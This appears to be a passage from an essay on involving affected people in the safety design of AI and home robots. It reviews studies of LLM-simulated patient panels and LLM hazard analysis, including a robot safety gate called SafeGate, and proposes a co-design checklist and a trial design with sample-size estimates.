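A team can ask a language model to play any kind of patient at any hour, which may seem to solve the problems of both cost and recruitment. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (Steele, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) presents Panelyze, a program that does this for research proposals. It creates imaginary patients whose characteristics match census figures, lets researchers edit their life stories, and writes a discussion among them. In the one case the paper reports in full, a proposal for a ten-year heart trial, the simulated discussion included the point that people could lose wages by attending clinics.

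Steele and colleagues say that early comparisons with real patient panels showed considerable agreement, and that each kind of panel also raised topics the other missed. They do not report how many topics these were or how serious. For safety, the topics that only the real patients raised matter most, because a single missed hazard may be fatal even if the list is otherwise complete. They intend the program to supplement real panels, and acknowledge that researchers have yet to test its main assumption, that an imaginary patient with the right characteristics is a reasonable proxy for a real one.

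Language models may be poor substitutes for human participants. *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models tended to misrepresent the groups and understate the differences within them. Those differences matter for finding hazards, since a robot may be safe for most wheelchair users but dangerous for the few with unusually long footrests. Simulated patients in the Oxford chatbot trial also did not predict how real people would fail. Newer models may imitate people better, but a developer would need to test them against real users to find out.

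Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* that a better model would not solve the problem. They call it a category error to treat a model's output as lived experience, because the model produces text from patterns in its training data. That data may also underrepresent or distort the experiences of marginalised groups. They think even accurate simulations would displace the people concerned and deprive researchers of what they learn by talking to those people.

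Lammons and colleagues present an argument rather than a new experiment, and three of the four work in patient involvement, so they have a professional interest in its survival. If the only aim were to find hazards, a model that found as many as patients do would be a strong counterargument. But it would not answer someone who claims a right to a say, because a simulation cannot exercise that right on anyone's behalf. They welcome AI that helps people take part, for example by translating or adding captions. They advise asking whether a person could answer a question from experience and, if so, putting it to at least one such person.

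Models are more convincing as a way to suggest possible hazards for people to check. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yi Qi and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to help apply STPA to an emergency brake and an electricity management system. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but it had the potential to outperform human experts when the work was carefully divided between it and people. Because the comparison was with experts, the results do not show whether ChatGPT could replace the people at risk.

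Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, go further and automate the listing of hazards each time someone gives a robot a command. Their program, SafeGate, works in four main steps:

1. A language model considers the task alone, then the surroundings, then the user. At each level it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the action would leave behind, such as an object someone could trip over.
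2. The model lists relevant facts it does not know about the user, so that the program does not assume they are harmless.
3. The program matches each hazard to a template written by people, which contains conditions for preventing it.
4. Fixed rules determine whether the program accepts the command, rejects it or asks a person for more information. If it accepts, the conditions become constraints that the robot must respect during the task.

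On 230 invented tasks, SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands and accepted 77 of the 83 safe ones. But it asked for more information on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, for which asking was the right response. On its own, GPT-4o, the model inside SafeGate, asked for more information on 91% of the ambiguous commands, but also on 48% of the safe ones. GPT-4o is old, and a newer model might ask more selectively.

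The perfect score on unsafe commands covers only dangers that experts recognised, because experts labelled the tasks. Obi and colleagues also wrote the first templates themselves. Users get some influence over the constraints, but only when SafeGate detects a hazard that fits no template and prompts them to create one.

The ambiguous commands show why a robot still needs information from people. One was to bring a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, with no mention of what the bottle contained. A model can identify that the contents matter, but someone in the house has to say what they are.

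A team can use a model to find hazards that tired people overlook, or to check whether a hazard in one step could also occur in another. The team should first ask participants what hazards they see, because people who are shown a long list may only comment on it. A current model's list would probably include the blocked kerb ramp, since wheelchair users have written about it. A model cannot supply what nobody has recorded, such as the look by which a carer recognises that a resident is in pain. People who write little, including many with severe cognitive impairments, provide the least training data, and they may most need a robot's protection.

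### A checklist for claims of participation

Anyone who reads that users "co-designed" a system can ask five questions.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the room? | "Stakeholders", or patients simulated by a model | The number of people in each role, including those a failure would hurt worst |
| Which decision was open? | The colour of the alert | The alarm threshold, or whether to use the system at all |
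| What changed? | "Feedback informed the design" | The old limit, the new limit and the comment that led to the change |
| Which requests did the team refuse, and why? | No record | A list of refusals with reasons, which participants have seen |
| Who checked the result? | The people who ran the workshops | An independent tester, and participants who saw what the rule does in cases they know |

The question about refusals is often the most revealing. If a project's report lists no refusals, participants may have asked for very little, or the report may leave out the difficult requests. Based on their work with patients on a chatbot called MARVIN, Jaiswal, Ma and Lebouché (2025) recommend sharing decision-making power and keeping transparent records of decisions. Such records would let an outsider answer most of the five questions.

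The home robot's revised rule about falls does badly on this checklist. Its developers explain clearly what changed, but there is no sign that users decided on the change, and a rule checker's approval only partly answers the last question.

Good answers show that participants had a real chance to influence a system, but showing that they made it safer requires a comparison.

### A trial that researchers could run

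Counting injuries would be the most direct test, but it would require a very large trial. Suppose a home robot seriously injures one user in 1,000 each year, and that participation would halve that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 47,000 users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counted hazards instead could be far smaller.

Researchers could recruit 34 teams of three professionals, such as two engineers and a nurse, and pair teams with similar experience. A coin toss would decide which team in each pair gained two affected people, such as someone who has fallen at home and a carer. The other team would gain two more professionals to keep the teams the same size, since a larger team might find more hazards regardless of who was on it. All teams would have one day to analyse the same prototype, using the same language model.

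The organisers would plant 20 faults in the design. Which faults they choose could decide the result, because wheelchair users would probably do best on blocked ramps and engineers on failing sensors. A separate panel of engineers and affected people should therefore choose the faults from real incident reports and fix the mix of types in advance. The researchers should also publish the results for each type, since an average could hide that each group finds faults the other misses.

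Each team would describe its hazards on a standard form. An editor would remove clues to the team's identity, such as "my wheelchair". Judges who did not know which team had written a form would then compare it with the planted faults. They would also rate any other hazards for severity and plausibility, because a team might find a real danger that the organisers had overlooked. Implausible hazards should count against a team, or it could win by listing everything it could think of. The organisers could also add lists written by a language model alone, without telling the judges.

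If the all-professional teams found ten of the 20 faults on average, with a standard deviation of three, 17 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 13. This would take 170 people for one day, plus the organisers and judges. Detecting an improvement to only 12 would take about 36 teams in each group.

The trial could also test whether better lists lead to safer designs. Each team would write constraints for the five worst hazards on its list, and engineers who did not know who was on the team would build them into a simulated robot. The organisers would then run the same scenarios on every version and count the simulated injuries. They should also count how often the robot failed to do its job, because constraints could reduce injuries simply by stopping the robot from working.

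A single day would probably favour the professionals, who already know how to analyse hazards. People would also not have time to notice what becomes clear only after living with a machine. In a longer version, every team could have the prototype for a month, and the affected people could use it at home under supervision.
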